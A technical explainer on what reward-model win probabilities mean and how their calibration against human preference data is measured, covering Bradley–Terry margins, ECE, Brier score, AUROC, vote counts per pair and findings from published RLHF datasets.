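# Calibration of reward model preference probabilities

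## What does a reward model's win probability mean?

A reward model is a neural network that takes a prompt and a response and returns a single number, or score, for how much people would like the response. Developers use reward models mainly in reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the training method behind much of the style and manner of assistants such as ChatGPT. A score on its own has no unit, but the difference between the scores of two responses to the same prompt implies a probability that a person comparing them will prefer the higher-scoring one. A reward model is calibrated if these probabilities match how often people actually prefer the higher-scoring response.

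*Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2026) describes the pipeline in three steps. Developers first train a language model to follow instructions. They then gather human comparisons of responses and fit a reward model to them. Finally, a reinforcement learning algorithm adjusts the language model, now called the policy, so that its responses earn high scores from the reward model. Most developers also add a penalty that keeps the policy close to its starting point. The comparisons come from people called annotators. In the interface that *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment* (Askell, Bai and colleagues, 2021) describes, an annotator types a request, sees two responses, and picks one, usually after being told to choose the more helpful and honest response. Each choice gives one training example: a prompt, a chosen response and a rejected response. The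 reward model is normally a language model with a small extra layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the response into a score.

### From scores to probabilities

The link between scores and probabilities is an assumption that dates from 1952, the Bradley–Terry model. It gives each item a positive strength and sets the chance that one item beats another to its share of their combined strength. If each strength is the exponential of a score r, the formula becomes

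P(A preferred to B) = e^r(A) / (e^r(A) + e^r(B)) = σ(r(A) − r(B)),

where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^−z) is the logistic function. The difference r(A) − r(B) is the margin, and the probability that comes out is the implied win probability. Run backwards, the formula says that the margin equals the log-odds of the preference, ln(p/(1−p)).

| Margin | Implied win probability | Odds |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 to 1 |
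| 0.5 | 62% | 1.6 to 1 |
| 1 | 73% | 2.7 to 1 |
| 2 | 88% | 7.4 to 1 |
| 3 | 95% | 20 to 1 |

Training minimises the log loss over all comparisons. For one comparison, the loss is −ln σ(r(chosen) − r(rejected)). If the model scores A above B by a margin of 1, the loss is 0.31 when the annotator picks A and 1.31 when the annotator picks B. At large margins, the loss is almost zero if the annotator agrees with the model and roughly equal to the margin if not.

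The formula uses only the difference between scores, as Lambert points out, so adding a constant c to both has no effect: (r(A) + c) − (r(B) + c) = r(A) − r(B). Because annotators normally compare responses to the same prompt, c can differ from prompt to prompt. A reward model could add 5 to every response about cooking and subtract 5 from every response about tax law without changing its loss or any of its implied win probabilities. A score of 4 therefore doesn't imply a probability by itself, and the training data hasn't tested how a 4 on one prompt compares with a 1 on another. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models in Preference-Based Reward Modeling* (2024) notes that the theory doesn't restrict comparisons to a single prompt. Comparisons across prompts would fix these constants relative to one another.

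Multiplying every score by a constant changes the win probabilities. Doubling the scores, for example, turns a 73% into an 88% and an 88% into a 98%, but leaves the ranking of responses the same. Accuracy, the share of comparisons in which the higher score goes to the response that people chose, also stays the same, so calibration has to be checked separately.

The formula also requires margins to add up. If A leads B by 1 and B leads C by 1, then A must lead C by 2, and the model has to predict that 88% of people prefer A to C, even if their actual preferences differ. Lambert describes the Bradley–Terry form as a useful approximation of human preferences that often works well, which seems right.

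### What calibration requires

Write p̂ for the implied win probability of A over B, and let Y be 1 if the comparison comes out for A and 0 if it comes out for B. The model is calibrated if, for every p between 0 and 1,

Pr(Y = 1 | p̂ = p) = p.

If a reward model is calibrated, the favoured response wins, for example, 70% of the pairs to which the model gives 70%. If it wins only 60% of them, the model is overconfident, because its probabilities are further from 50% than the observed rates. If it wins 80%, the model is underconfident. *Calibrated Preference Learning* (Thies, Bengs and colleagues, 2026) defines calibration for models that rank any number of items, and this condition on pairs is the special case for two.

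The condition is easier to satisfy than it looks. If the responses in each pair are labelled A and B at random, a model that gives 50% to every pair satisfies it perfectly. Such a model is useless because it lacks discrimination, the ability to give different probabilities to pairs on which people's rates of agreement differ. Errors can also cancel within a group. Thies and colleagues give the example of a 30% rain forecast, which passes the test even if it rains on 20% of one kind of day and 40% of another, provided the average is 30%. The same can happen with preference data. Suppose a reward model gives the favoured response a 70% probability in every pair in a group. If 90% of people prefer that response in half of the pairs and 50% prefer it in the other half, the group passes, although the probability is wrong for every pair.

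A stricter standard compares the predicted probability for each pair with the true fraction of annotators who prefer the first response. *Pairwise Calibrated Rewards for Pluralistic Alignment* (Halpern, Procaccia and colleagues, 2025) averages the squared gap between the two over pairs. Its predicted probability is the weighted share of reward functions in an ensemble that rank the first response higher, rather than the logistic function of a single margin, but the same comparison works for a single reward model. The comparison is expensive because each pair needs votes from multiple annotators, since one vote gives very little information about the fraction.

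"Calibration" has other meanings in this literature. Leng, Huang and colleagues (2024), in *Taming Overconfidence in LLMs*, use "reward calibration" for changes to RLHF that stop a language model from stating too much confidence in its answers. Askell and colleagues call an assistant calibrated if it is correct 80% of the time when it claims 80% confidence. Both uses concern the confidence a language model states, which doesn't determine whether a reward model's margins are well calibrated.

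### One person, the majority, or the correct answer

The definition doesn't specify what determines how a comparison "comes out". Published work uses three different targets: the choice of one randomly drawn annotator, the majority's choice, and a verified correct answer. A single pair can show how much these targets differ. Suppose for now that the whole population is 10 people, and 7 of them prefer A to B.

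If the target is one randomly drawn person's choice, the correct probability is 70% and the correct margin is ln(0.7/0.3) = 0.85. Halpern and colleagues define this probability as the chance that an annotator drawn uniformly from the population prefers one response to the other. This agreement rate, and therefore the correct margin, depends on which population the annotator is drawn from. *Crowd-Calibrator* (2024), a study of subjective classification tasks, similarly treats each label as a single sample of the crowd's opinion, not as the truth about the item.

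The log loss aims at this target of its own accord, provided the training data consists of individual choices. With a share q of people preferring A, the average loss at margin m is

q · ln(1 + e^−m) + (1 − q) · ln(1 + e^m),

and its slope with respect to m is σ(m) − q. The slope is zero exactly where the implied win probability equals q. For q = 0.7 the average loss is 0.61 at a margin of 0.85, 0.69 at a margin of 0, and 0.95 at a margin of 3. An overconfident margin on a contested pair, one on which annotators split, can therefore cost more than no preference at all. This is a statement about the ideal minimum; whether a large network trained on finite data gets there is an empirical matter.

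Ties are a small complication because the Bradley–Terry model has no outcome for a person who likes both responses equally. *From Uncertain Judgments to Calibrated Rankings* (2026) converts the score gaps of language model judges into probabilities and compares those probabilities with individual human choices. It excludes human ties when fitting the conversion and, as a check, refits it with each tie counted as half a win.

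The majority verdict is a different target. Dataset builders often collect several votes per pair and keep only the winner. *Diverging Preferences* (2024) examines Bradley–Terry reward models trained on such labels and groups their predictions by how much the annotators agreed. Once the ten votes are reduced to "A wins", the label is 1 and the loss is ln(1 + e^−m), which keeps falling as the score margin m grows. The model can therefore always reduce its loss on that pair by pushing the scores further apart, and no finite margin is optimal.

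If the ten people are only a sample from a larger population, their votes don't make the population's majority certain, so the correct margin for it is finite. The figures below assume that, before anyone votes, every possible split of the population is equally likely.

| Votes for A | Correct margin for one person's choice | Correct margin for the population's majority |
|---|---|---|
| 7 of 10 | 0.69 | 2.1 |
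| 70 of 100 | 0.83 | 10.5 |
| 70% of everyone | 0.85 | unbounded |

As more votes come in and the split stays at 70:30, the margin for one person's choice rises toward 0.85. It starts lower because, with only ten votes, there is a fair chance that the true split is more even. The margin for the majority's choice keeps growing without limit, so a reward model cannot be calibrated to both.

*Stop Measuring Calibration When Humans Disagree* (Baan et al., 2022) shows that a model that perfectly predicts how people's votes split can look miscalibrated when it is scored against the majority label. The paper uses natural language inference, a task in which people judge whether one sentence follows from another, with 100 human votes per item. It tests an oracle that outputs the true vote shares for each item. Scored against the majority label, the oracle had an expected calibration error (the average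 gap between predicted probability and observed frequency) of 0.25, worse than the 0.14 of an ordinary trained classifier on the same data. The oracle's top choice always matches the majority, so its accuracy is 100%, but its average confidence is only about 75% because people disagree. The items came from a set chosen for borderline agreement, which makes the penalty larger than it would be on typical data, but any disagreement produces some penalty.

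Baan and colleagues conclude that evaluators should compare predictions with the full distribution of human judgements. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) objects that this makes matching the share of annotators calibration by definition, even though in some domains the question has a correct answer and the share is a poor guide to it. If many judges err independently and each is more often right than wrong, the majority is almost certainly right even though the share stays moderate. Suppose exactly one of A and B is a correct solution to an arithmetic problem, both are equally likely at the outset, and each of ten people has an independent 70% chance of identifying it. A 7 to 3 vote for A then makes A correct with probability 97%, a margin of 3.4. If instead the voters share a misconception, A may well be wrong, and the correct margin is negative. The vote alone doesn't show whether the voters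 erred independently or shared a misconception. According to *On the Calibration of Crowdsourcing Aggregators* (2026), vote shares can also serve as probabilities of correctness only if, for example, the leading option is correct on 60% of all questions where it has 60% of the vote. Only some pools of questions and voters will meet that condition.

Several published claims that a reward model is calibrated are based on how well its probabilities predict which response is correct. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* (2026) reports an error of 5.18% for its best model on RewardBench, a benchmark of response pairs, measured against labels that GPT-4o and humans had verified. *WildReward* (2026) uses a similar test. It fits a logistic curve from margins to the labels of half the pairs in another benchmark, tests the curve on the other half, and calls the model well calibrated.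 Thies and colleagues test reward models on RewardBench 2, where the model has to pick one response out of four. A benchmark that names a single winner per item doesn't record how people's preferences split, so a model can have a low error on it and still be severely overconfident on pairs that people disagree about. A reward model trained on pairs of correct and incorrect solutions is still a Bradley–Terry model, as Lambert observes, with the same formula and loss, but its 90% now refers to correctness.

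The appropriate target depends on the task. Whether a program passes its tests doesn't depend on how people vote, but which of two summaries reads better is mostly a matter of preference. For summaries, the natural meaning of the win probability is the agreement rate, since training on individual choices pushes the model's prediction toward that rate.

### Disagreement and model uncertainty

An implied win probability of 50% can arise because people split evenly over the pair, in which case it is correct and more data will not change it. It can also arise because the training set held few comparisons of this kind, so the margin is little better than a guess. More data would then change the probability, perhaps to 90%. Doubt about the score that more data would remove is called model uncertainty. Disagreement among people remains however much data anyone collects. Baan and colleagues note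 that more judgements make the estimate of the vote split more precise. If 70% of people prefer A, the standard error is about 14 percentage points with ten votes, 5 with a hundred and 1.4 with a thousand, but 30% of people still prefer B in every case.

A single margin cannot distinguish disagreement among annotators from the model's uncertainty about their preferences. A margin of 0 can result from an even split or from that uncertainty, and a margin of 3 on an unfamiliar kind of prompt may reflect near-unanimity or just arbitrary extrapolation.

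You also can't tell from a margin why people disagree. *Rethinking Bradley-Terry Models* assumes that annotators with zero ability choose at random, and that as ability grows without limit they always choose the better response. Under this assumption, annotators who all share one ranking can still produce a 70% rate by making mistakes. Halpern and colleagues instead give each annotator a settled preference, so 70% means that seven people in ten prefer A. They add that once a dataset drops the annotators' identities, infinitely many mixtures of people could have produced the same rates. The calibrated margin is 0.85 under either explanation. If the split comes from mistakes, A is the better response and nearly everyone would be happier with it, but if it comes from differences in taste, three people in ten are worse off with A.

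## How is calibration measured on preference data?

To test a reward model's calibration, an evaluator uses the model to score both responses in pairs that were not in its training data. The evaluator converts the difference between the two scores into a probability that a given response is preferred, then groups pairs with similar probabilities and compares each group's average probability with the share of pairs in which that response was preferred. Some seemingly minor choices in this procedure can make an overconfident model look better than a calibrated one.

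### Orienting the pairs

An implied win probability belongs to one of the two responses, so the evaluator has to decide which response in each pair to track. The evaluator can pick one at random or, as *Diverging Preferences* does, pick the one with the higher score. If the higher-scoring response is tracked, all probabilities lie between 50% and 100%, and the observed rate is the share of pairs in which people chose that response.

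Calibration can't be measured by tracking the response that the annotator chose, because that response wins every pair, whatever the model predicted. This mistake is easy to make because preference datasets usually store each pair as a chosen and a rejected response. Suppose a reward model gives the response it scores higher a 70% probability of winning in every pair, and annotators choose that response 70% of the time. The model is perfectly calibrated, so its true error is zero. If the evaluator tracks the chosen response, however, 70% of the pairs have a predicted probability of 70%, the other 30% have a predicted probability of 30%, and the observed win rate is 100% in both groups. The apparent error is 0.7 × 0.3 + 0.3 × 0.7 = 0.42. A model that ranks every pair the same way but gives the higher-scored response 100% has a true error of 0.30 and an apparent error of 0.30, so it wrongly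 appears better calibrated than the first model.

*Subspace Inference Enables Efficient Active Reward Learning from Preferences* (2026) stores the preferred item second in every pair, so the label is always 1, and gives this as the reason its calibration plots cover only half of the probability range. This ordering does no harm if the evaluator switches to the probability of the item the model favours before grouping the pairs, which also produces a plot from 50% to 100%.

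### Bins, reliability diagrams and ECE

Few pairs get exactly the same predicted probability, so the evaluator groups them into bins. Evaluators commonly use ten bins of equal width between 0 and 1. Only the upper five contain any pairs if the evaluator records each pair's probability for the response the model scores higher. A reliability diagram plots the observed rate in each bin against the average predicted probability. A calibrated model's points lie on the diagonal, apart from sampling noise. An overconfident model's points lie below the diagonal where the predicted probability is above 0.5.

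The expected calibration error condenses the diagram into one number:

ECE = Σ (n_b / N) · |ȳ_b − p̄_b|,

where N is the number of pairs, n_b is the number in bin b, ȳ_b is the observed rate and p̄_b is the average prediction. The invented results below show the calculation for 1,000 pairs.

| Bin | Pairs | Average prediction | Observed rate | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50–60% | 100 | 55% | 53% | 2 points |
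| 60–70% | 200 | 65% | 60% | 5 points |
| 70–80% | 200 | 75% | 66% | 9 points |
| 80–90% | 200 | 85% | 72% | 13 points |
| 90–100% | 300 | 96% | 81% | 15 points |

Weighting each gap by its number of pairs gives an ECE of 10.1 points, or 0.101. The formula drops the sign of each gap, so you need the diagram or the table to see that this model is overconfident rather than underconfident. Thies and colleagues suggest that a model with an ECE above about 0.1 on pairs is clearly uncalibrated.

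Dropping the sign also means that sampling noise only pushes ECE up. With 500 pairs spread evenly over the five bins, a perfectly calibrated model would have an ECE of about 0.03 by chance. With 10,000 pairs, it would be about 0.007. Using more bins increases the noise, while using fewer lets overconfidence and underconfidence cancel within a bin. An ECE is therefore hard to interpret without the number of pairs and bins, and small differences between models tested on a few hundred pairs are probably noise.

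ECE also depends on accuracy. A model that assigns nearly 100% probability to one response in every pair has an ECE roughly equal to its error rate, so on an easy benchmark even an extremely overconfident model has a modest ECE. *Learning Ordinal Probabilistic Reward from Preferences* reports that ECE falls from 26.7% for the baseline to 5.2% for the best model, while accuracy rises from 69.6% to 90.9%. A model that was always certain would have an ECE of 30.4% at the baseline's accuracy and 9.1% at the best model's. The best model's ECE is below 9.1%, but much of the drop from the baseline could have come from higher accuracy rather than better estimates of uncertainty.

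### What ECE leaves out

ECE can miss a complete lack of discrimination because errors can cancel within a bin. If half of the pairs in a test set have an agreement rate of 50% and half have 90%, a model that gives every favourite a probability of 70% has an ECE of zero.

Two other scores catch this failure. The Brier score is the average squared gap between the prediction and the outcome, which is 1 or 0:

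Brier = (1/N) Σ (p̂ − y)².

The log loss is the same quantity that reward models minimise in training:

Log loss = −(1/N) Σ [y ln p̂ + (1 − y) ln(1 − p̂)].

Both are proper scores, meaning that a model gets the best average result on a pair by predicting its true agreement rate. If that rate is q and the model predicts p̂, the expected Brier score is (p̂ − q)² + q(1 − q). The last term comes from disagreement among people, and no model can reduce it.

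The table compares three models on the test set with rates of 50% and 90%. All three assign the higher probability to the same response in each pair, so each has an accuracy of 70%.

| Predictions on the even pairs and the 90% pairs | ECE | Brier score | Log loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| 70% and 70% | 0 | 0.210 | 0.611 |
| 50% and 90% | 0 | 0.170 | 0.509 |
| 60% and 98% | 0.09 | 0.178 | 0.561 |

ECE doesn't distinguish the flat 70% predictions from the exactly correct ones, and it ranks the overconfident model last. The Brier score and log loss both rank the overconfident model well above the flat one, because it gives the contested pairs lower probabilities. On this test set, a complete lack of discrimination worsens both scores more than moderate overconfidence does.

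The Brier score and log loss differ mainly in how they treat extreme predictions. If a model assigns a 99.9% probability to a response that 90% of people prefer, its expected log loss is 0.69, about the same as for a coin flip. Its expected Brier score is 0.10, compared with 0.25 for a coin flip and 0.09 for a prediction of 90%. Log loss therefore suits evaluators who want to penalize near-certainty on pairs where people disagree. The best achievable value of either score depends on how much people disagree, so no fixed value counts as good, and the scores are only useful for comparing models on the same pairs.

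### Can small margins pick out contested pairs?

A more direct check splits the results by how much the annotators agreed. *Diverging Preferences* separates pairs in which no annotator rejected the majority's choice from pairs in which annotators disagreed about the better response. It then compares the two groups by the average probability that the reward model gives to the response it scores higher. A model with good discrimination should give clearly lower probabilities in the contested pairs.

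The averages only show whether the groups differ overall. To measure how well the margin separates individual pairs, the same paper uses the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve (AUROC). The evaluator sets a cutoff, flags every pair with a smaller margin as contested, and records the share of contested pairs correctly flagged and the share of agreed pairs wrongly flagged. Raising the cutoff from zero traces a curve of these two shares, and the AUROC is the area under it.

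The AUROC is also the chance that a randomly drawn contested pair has a smaller margin than a randomly drawn agreed pair. If two contested pairs have margins of 0.3 and 1.2 and two agreed pairs have margins of 0.8 and 2.5, the contested pair has the smaller margin in three of the four match-ups, so the AUROC is 0.75. A value of 1 means perfect separation, and random margins would give 0.5. Below 0.5, contested pairs tend to have the larger margins.

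AUROC depends only on the order of the margins. Multiplying them all by ten changes every implied win probability but not the AUROC, so a badly overconfident model can have a perfect AUROC. AUROC therefore complements ECE, which would change with the scale but can be low even when the model discriminates poorly. *Crowd-Calibrator* uses AUROC for another purpose, to test whether a classifier's confidence separates its correct answers from its incorrect ones. A high AUROC on that test doesn't imply that the classifier's confidence is low where humans disagree.

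### How many votes does each pair need?

Splitting pairs by agreement requires several votes per pair, and most datasets have only a few. MultiPref, a dataset of about 10,000 pairs of chatbot responses, has four annotators per pair. HelpSteer2, a dataset of response ratings, has three to five. With so few votes, the standard error of a vote share, which is √(q(1 − q)/n) for n independent votes, is large. The table gives this error for a pair on which the population splits evenly.

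| Votes | Standard error of the share | Chance that all votes agree |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 29 points | 25% |
| 4 | 25 points | 12.5% |
| 5 | 22 points | 6.3% |
| 10 | 16 points | 0.2% |
| 100 | 5 points | practically zero |

With four votes per pair, one in eight pairs on which annotators overall are evenly split will look unanimous. The "agreed" group in any such dataset will therefore contain contested pairs, and the "contested" group will contain pairs on which nearly everyone agrees but one dissenter happened to vote. If each pair in the earlier test set, with rates of 50% and 90%, got four votes, a model that predicted every rate exactly would average 84% on the unanimous pairs and 61% on the others. Its AUROC for telling the two groups apart would be 0.78, not 1. *Diverging Preferences* reduces this problem by counting a pair as contested for its AUROC only if some annotators significantly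 preferred one response and others significantly preferred the other, which holds for 11% of MultiPref and 15% of HelpSteer2. Some noise remains, so an AUROC well short of 1 doesn't prove that the model is at fault.

Published agreement figures also need careful reading. Halpern and colleagues report that the average share of annotators on the majority side is 63% in MultiPref, 74% in HelpSteer2 and 84% in a set of Reddit summaries with about 7.6 annotators per pair. If people were evenly split on every pair, four independent votes would still produce an average majority share of 69%, because a 3 to 1 vote is more common than a 2 to 2 vote. MultiPref's figure is lower than this, most likely because its annotators can declare a tie, so it can't simply be read as an average agreement rate.

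Having few votes per pair also inflates a model's measured error. Halpern and colleagues prove that the average squared gap between predictions and observed vote shares equals the true squared error plus a constant, the average of q(1 − q)/n, where q is a pair's true preference probability and n is its number of votes. On evenly split pairs with four votes each, the constant is 0.0625. A model that is wrong by 10 points on every pair has a true squared error of 0.01, so its measured error would be 0.0725, most of it noise. Because the constant is the same for every model, comparisons between models on the same data remain fair. An evaluator with at least two independent votes per pair can also estimate the constant, by averaging s(1 − s)/(n − 1) over pairs with vote share s, and subtract it.

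This only works for squared gaps. Baan and colleagues use the total variation distance, which for two options is the absolute gap between the prediction and the vote share. They have 100 votes per item, so the vote share is close to the true share. With one vote per pair, the absolute gap would reward overconfidence: if 70% of people prefer A, the expected gap is 0.42 for a prediction of 70% but 0.30 for 100%. Tracking the chosen response gave the same numbers for the same reason.

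Baan and colleagues also offer a way to judge whether an error is large. They drew 20 of the 100 votes for each item and treated the vote shares as the predictions of a near-ideal classifier. Measured against all 100 votes, two such classifiers had almost identical distributions of errors, while a trained language model made some much larger errors. An evaluator could make the same comparison with preference pairs, given enough votes on a small test set.

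Single votes can still test calibration itself. In a bin of 1,000 pairs with one vote each and an observed rate of 70%, the standard error is about 1.4 points, which is small enough to detect serious overconfidence. But the votes would look the same whether every pair in the bin had a rate of 70% or half had 50% and half had 90%. A second vote on each pair distinguishes these cases. Two annotators would agree on 58% of the pairs in the uniform bin and 66% in the mixed one, a difference that is easy to detect with 1,000 pairs. With a fixed budget, it makes sense to spread single votes over many pairs to test calibration, and to collect at least two votes per pair to measure how much disagreement varies within a bin. Estimating the agreement rate of an individual pair requires many votes on that pair.

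### From pairs to full rankings

A reward model can score any number of responses to a prompt, so its scores also imply probabilities for whole rankings. The Plackett–Luce model, the standard extension of the Bradley–Terry model, picks the top response with probability proportional to the exponential of its score, then picks each later response the same way from those that remain.

Thies and colleagues define several versions of calibration for such predictions. The strictest, full-rank calibration, requires that among all cases where the model predicts the same probability distribution over orderings, each ordering occurs at its predicted rate. Weaker versions concern only how people order a subset of the items or which items come first. Calibration on pairs is the subset version for two items. Full-rank calibration implies all the weaker versions, but none of them implies full-rank calibration.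 Calibration on subsets also doesn't imply calibration on the top places, or vice versa.

Their counterexample for pairs has three items, with all six orderings equally likely. The model gives a probability of 1/3 to the ordering 1, 2, 3, another 1/3 to its exact reverse, and 1/12 to each of the other four. This correctly gives each item in any pair a 50% chance of ranking above the other, but the probability of every full ordering is wrong. The model also gives item 2 a 1/6 probability of ranking first, when the true probability is 1/3.

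A reward model with a single score per response can't make exactly this mistake, since even odds on every pair force the three scores to be equal, which makes all orderings equally likely. But it can make the opposite mistake. Suppose two large camps of people rank three responses in opposite orders, so that the real rates are the lopsided ones from the example. Equal scores are then perfectly calibrated on pairs but imply a 1/3 chance that a person likes response 2 best, when only 1/6 do, and comparing pairs would never expose the error. Halpern and colleagues make a related point about their ensembles, that pairwise data isn't enough to determine how often people would rank each response first in a larger set, so people have to be asked for rankings or for the best of several.

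Thies and colleagues also found that fitting one consistent set of scores can worsen the calibration of pairwise probabilities. On real rankings of films and of political parties, training a separate classifier for each pair of items gave well-calibrated pairwise probabilities, but fitting Plackett–Luce strengths to those probabilities gave poorly calibrated ones. The items in these datasets are fixed and few, unlike responses from a language model, but the constraint on the scores is the same.

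They recommend testing pairs first and moving on to triples only if the result is acceptable. One reason is that full-rank calibration requires calibration on pairs, so a model that fails on pairs can't be full-rank calibrated. Another is that ECE becomes uninformative for long rankings. Five items already have 120 possible orderings, most with probabilities near zero, so the absolute gaps between predicted and observed probabilities are tiny however bad the model is.

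### The Pearson Distance Correlation

The measures so far all concern probabilities, apart from AUROC. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, a paper on training reward models to learn the strength of preferences, argue that calibration error is the wrong tool for measuring how well a model has learned strength. Their alternative, the Pearson Distance Correlation (PDC), is the ordinary correlation coefficient between the true and predicted sizes of the gap in utility, i.e. how much better one item is than another:

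PDC = Corr(|u(X) − u(X′)|, |û(X) − û(X′)|),

where u is the true utility, û is the model's score, and X and X′ are two randomly drawn items. A value of 1 means that the predicted gaps rise in exact proportion to the true ones, give or take a constant, and 0 means that their sizes are unrelated.

Kaufmann and colleagues criticize calibration error for three reasons. It changes when all scores are multiplied by a constant, although the policy with the highest expected reward stays the same. It mixes errors about which item people prefer with errors about how strongly they prefer it. It also has no fixed value that indicates a model has learned nothing about preference strength. To illustrate these problems, they started with perfect predictions for 1,000 synthetic items with known utilities and corrupted the predictions in two ways. Reversing the direction of some predicted preferences raised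 the calibration error but left the PDC at its maximum. Shuffling the sizes of the gaps steadily lowered the PDC to about zero. Doubling the utilities changed the calibration error but hardly affected the PDC.

Because of these properties, the PDC measures relative strength well but calibration poorly. Suppose the true margins on three pairs are 0.5, 1 and 2, which correspond to win probabilities of 62%, 73% and 88%. A model that predicts margins of 1.5, 3 and 6 has a PDC of 1, but its implied probabilities are 82%, 95% and 99.8%. A model that predicts 3, 3.5 and 4.5 also has a PDC of 1, although it gives 95% even to the pair that people find hardest to separate. The argument from scaling also holds only if training maximises the reward alone. With the usual penalty for moving away from the starting model, doubling the scores halves the penalty's weight relative to the reward.

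Real datasets don't contain true utilities, and the log-odds of the vote shares are a poor substitute when votes are few, since they are infinite for a unanimous vote of four. Kaufmann and colleagues propose training a Bradley–Terry model on the whole dataset and treating its scores as the true utilities when evaluating models trained on smaller subsets. This is reasonable for comparing how efficiently methods use data, but if the full-data model mistakenly gives large margins to contested pairs, a model with the same error will get a high PDC.

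## Do the predicted probabilities match human agreement?

*Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022) found that reward models trained only on helpfulness comparisons were very well calibrated on held-out pairs, while models trained on a mixture of helpfulness and harmlessness comparisons were slightly underconfident. Later research with several annotators per pair found that reward models are about as confident when annotators split as when they agree. Both findings can be true because a model's probabilities can be right on average at every level of confidence and still poorly predict which pairs people disagree about.

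### Calibration on held-out pairs

Bai and colleagues at Anthropic collected comparisons from mostly US-based crowdworkers who chatted with language models. Workers on the helpfulness task picked the better of two responses at each turn. Workers on the harmlessness task tried to provoke harmful responses and picked the more harmful one, which the reward model learned to score lower. The data for the calibration test consisted of about 96,000 helpfulness comparisons and 44,000 harmlessness comparisons.

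They normally held out 5% of the data for testing, but to study calibration they held out 35%, or about 49,000 comparisons. If these were split into 20 equal groups, the observed rate in each group would have a standard error of about one percentage point. They plotted how often the worker had chosen the higher-scoring response at each score margin, next to the logistic curve that a calibrated model would follow. They did not report an ECE to quantify "slightly underconfident", and because they plotted a single curve for the mixed data, we also can't tell whether the helpfulness pairs, the harmlessness pairs or both caused the underconfidence.

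The result holds for a particular group of workers. At one stage, roughly 20 of them accounted for about 80% of the data, so the training and test sets probably contain choices by mostly the same people. On a sample of about 320 test pairs, Anthropic's researchers agreed with the workers about 63% of the time. A model with exactly the right probabilities for the workers could therefore be badly calibrated for the researchers.

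The 63% also roughly indicates how much disagreement the probabilities had to reflect. If a share q of a population prefers A, two people drawn from it agree with probability q² + (1 − q)², which is 0.63 when q is about 0.76. So if the researchers and workers belonged to one population, even a perfect model could predict at most about 76% of individual choices. The researchers probably had somewhat different standards. If so, the workers agreed with each other more than 63% of the time.

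Bai and colleagues kept only comparisons in which the worker expressed more than the weakest available preference, which pushes the observed rates away from 50%. Suppose 60% of workers clearly prefer A, 20% clearly prefer B, and the other 20% barely care and would split evenly if they had to choose. A wins 75% of the clear preferences but only 70% of all choices. A model calibrated on the filtered data gives A 75%, which is slightly overconfident as a prediction of a randomly drawn worker's choice.

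Bai and colleagues also measured accuracy on pairs in which both responses scored above a threshold, and found that accuracy fell as they raised the threshold. Two high-scoring responses tend to have similar scores, and even a calibrated model is wrong more often on such pairs, so the drop doesn't imply that the model was miscalibrated on good responses. They list similar scores as one of three possible reasons for the drop, along with the difficulty of judging sophisticated responses and the small number of them in the training data. To separate these reasons, you would have to plot accuracy against the score margin for the high-scoring pairs alone.

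The probabilities were less reliable on pairs that differed from the training data than on held-out pairs, which resemble it. On a separate set of comparisons that tests helpfulness, honesty and harmlessness, the reward model chose the intended response 86% of the time, but it assigned a high probability to the worse response in three pairs. In each, the better response admitted ignorance, while the worse one looked thorough but was misleading. Bai and colleagues suspect that the human-written text in this set caused the errors, because the model had trained only on model-written responses. They limit their claim about calibration to pairs like those in the training data and to the range of scores they tested, and they report serious failures when they trained policies to reach much higher scores.

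### How often annotators disagree, and why

Bai and colleagues had only one choice per pair, so they could check average rates but not how much disagreement varied from pair to pair. *Diverging Preferences* uses the individual annotations behind MultiPref and HelpSteer2, whose creators had previously released them only in aggregated form.

In MultiPref, four annotators compare the two responses in each pair directly. They can call a tie or mark one response as slightly or significantly better. The dataset's creators recruited 189 people through Prolific. HelpSteer2 has about 12,000 pairs and draws on roughly 1,000 US-based workers. Its annotators rate the helpfulness of each response from 1 to 5 instead of comparing them, and the researchers treat a difference of one point as a slight preference and a larger difference as a significant one.

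The researchers count a pair as diverging if annotators disagreed about which response was better and at least one of them had a significant preference. Annotators diverged on 39% of pairs in MultiPref and 24% in HelpSteer2. Chance-corrected agreement, where 0 is the level expected by chance and 1 is perfect agreement, was 0.27 for MultiPref and 0.39 for HelpSteer2.

The standard release of HelpSteer2 leaves out the pairs with the most disagreement. A calibration test on that release would therefore miss many of the pairs on which a reward model is most likely to be overconfident.

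The researchers read samples of diverging pairs and sorted the reasons annotators disagreed into ten categories. A pair can have more than one cause, so the columns below add up to more than 100%.

| Cause of disagreement | MultiPref | HelpSteer2 |
|---|---|---|
| Length and level of detail | 38% | 44% |
| Formatting | 20% | 32% |
| Ambiguous prompt | 20% | 22% |
| Two different ways of refusing | 20% | 0% |
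| Safety | 16% | 0% |
| Aesthetic taste | 14% | 22% |
| Errors in a response | 14% | 24% |
| Technical complexity | 10% | 10% |
| Complying or refusing | 5% | 4% |
| What the model claims it can do | 4% | 4% |

One MultiPref prompt asks whether a gold or silver necklace makes a better gift. One response lists factors to consider in 356 words, while the other takes 53 words and leaves the choice to personal preference. Neither is wrong, so people could reasonably disagree about which is better.

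The researchers conclude that most disagreement reflects individual preferences, though annotation errors also account for a fair share, especially in HelpSteer2. They categorized the disagreements from their own reading of the pairs, since they didn't ask the annotators for reasons. When three of the researchers independently labelled 50 new pairs from each dataset, their chance-corrected agreement was about 0.6, so the percentages are approximate.

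For calibration, the cause of a disagreement matters less than whether a model could have predicted it. Length and formatting are visible in the text, so a model could in principle learn that people often disagree when choosing between a long answer and a short one, and give such pairs probabilities near 50%.

### Are reward models less confident on contested pairs?

To see whether reward models learn this, the researchers trained Bradley–Terry models on each dataset, starting from the language model Llama-3-8B-Instruct. They trained one version on the majority's choice for each pair and another on every annotator's label as a separate example. The table gives the average probability, on held-out pairs, that each model assigned to the response it scored higher.

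| Held-out pairs | MultiPref, majority labels | MultiPref, every label | HelpSteer2, majority labels | HelpSteer2, every label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No annotator rejected the majority's choice | 79% | 67% | 75% | 72% |
| Most annotators called a tie | 66% | 58% | 67% | 63% |
| Annotators diverged | 80% | 66% | 72% | 68% |
| Annotators diverged, with significant preferences on both sides | 82% | 69% | 73% | 69% |

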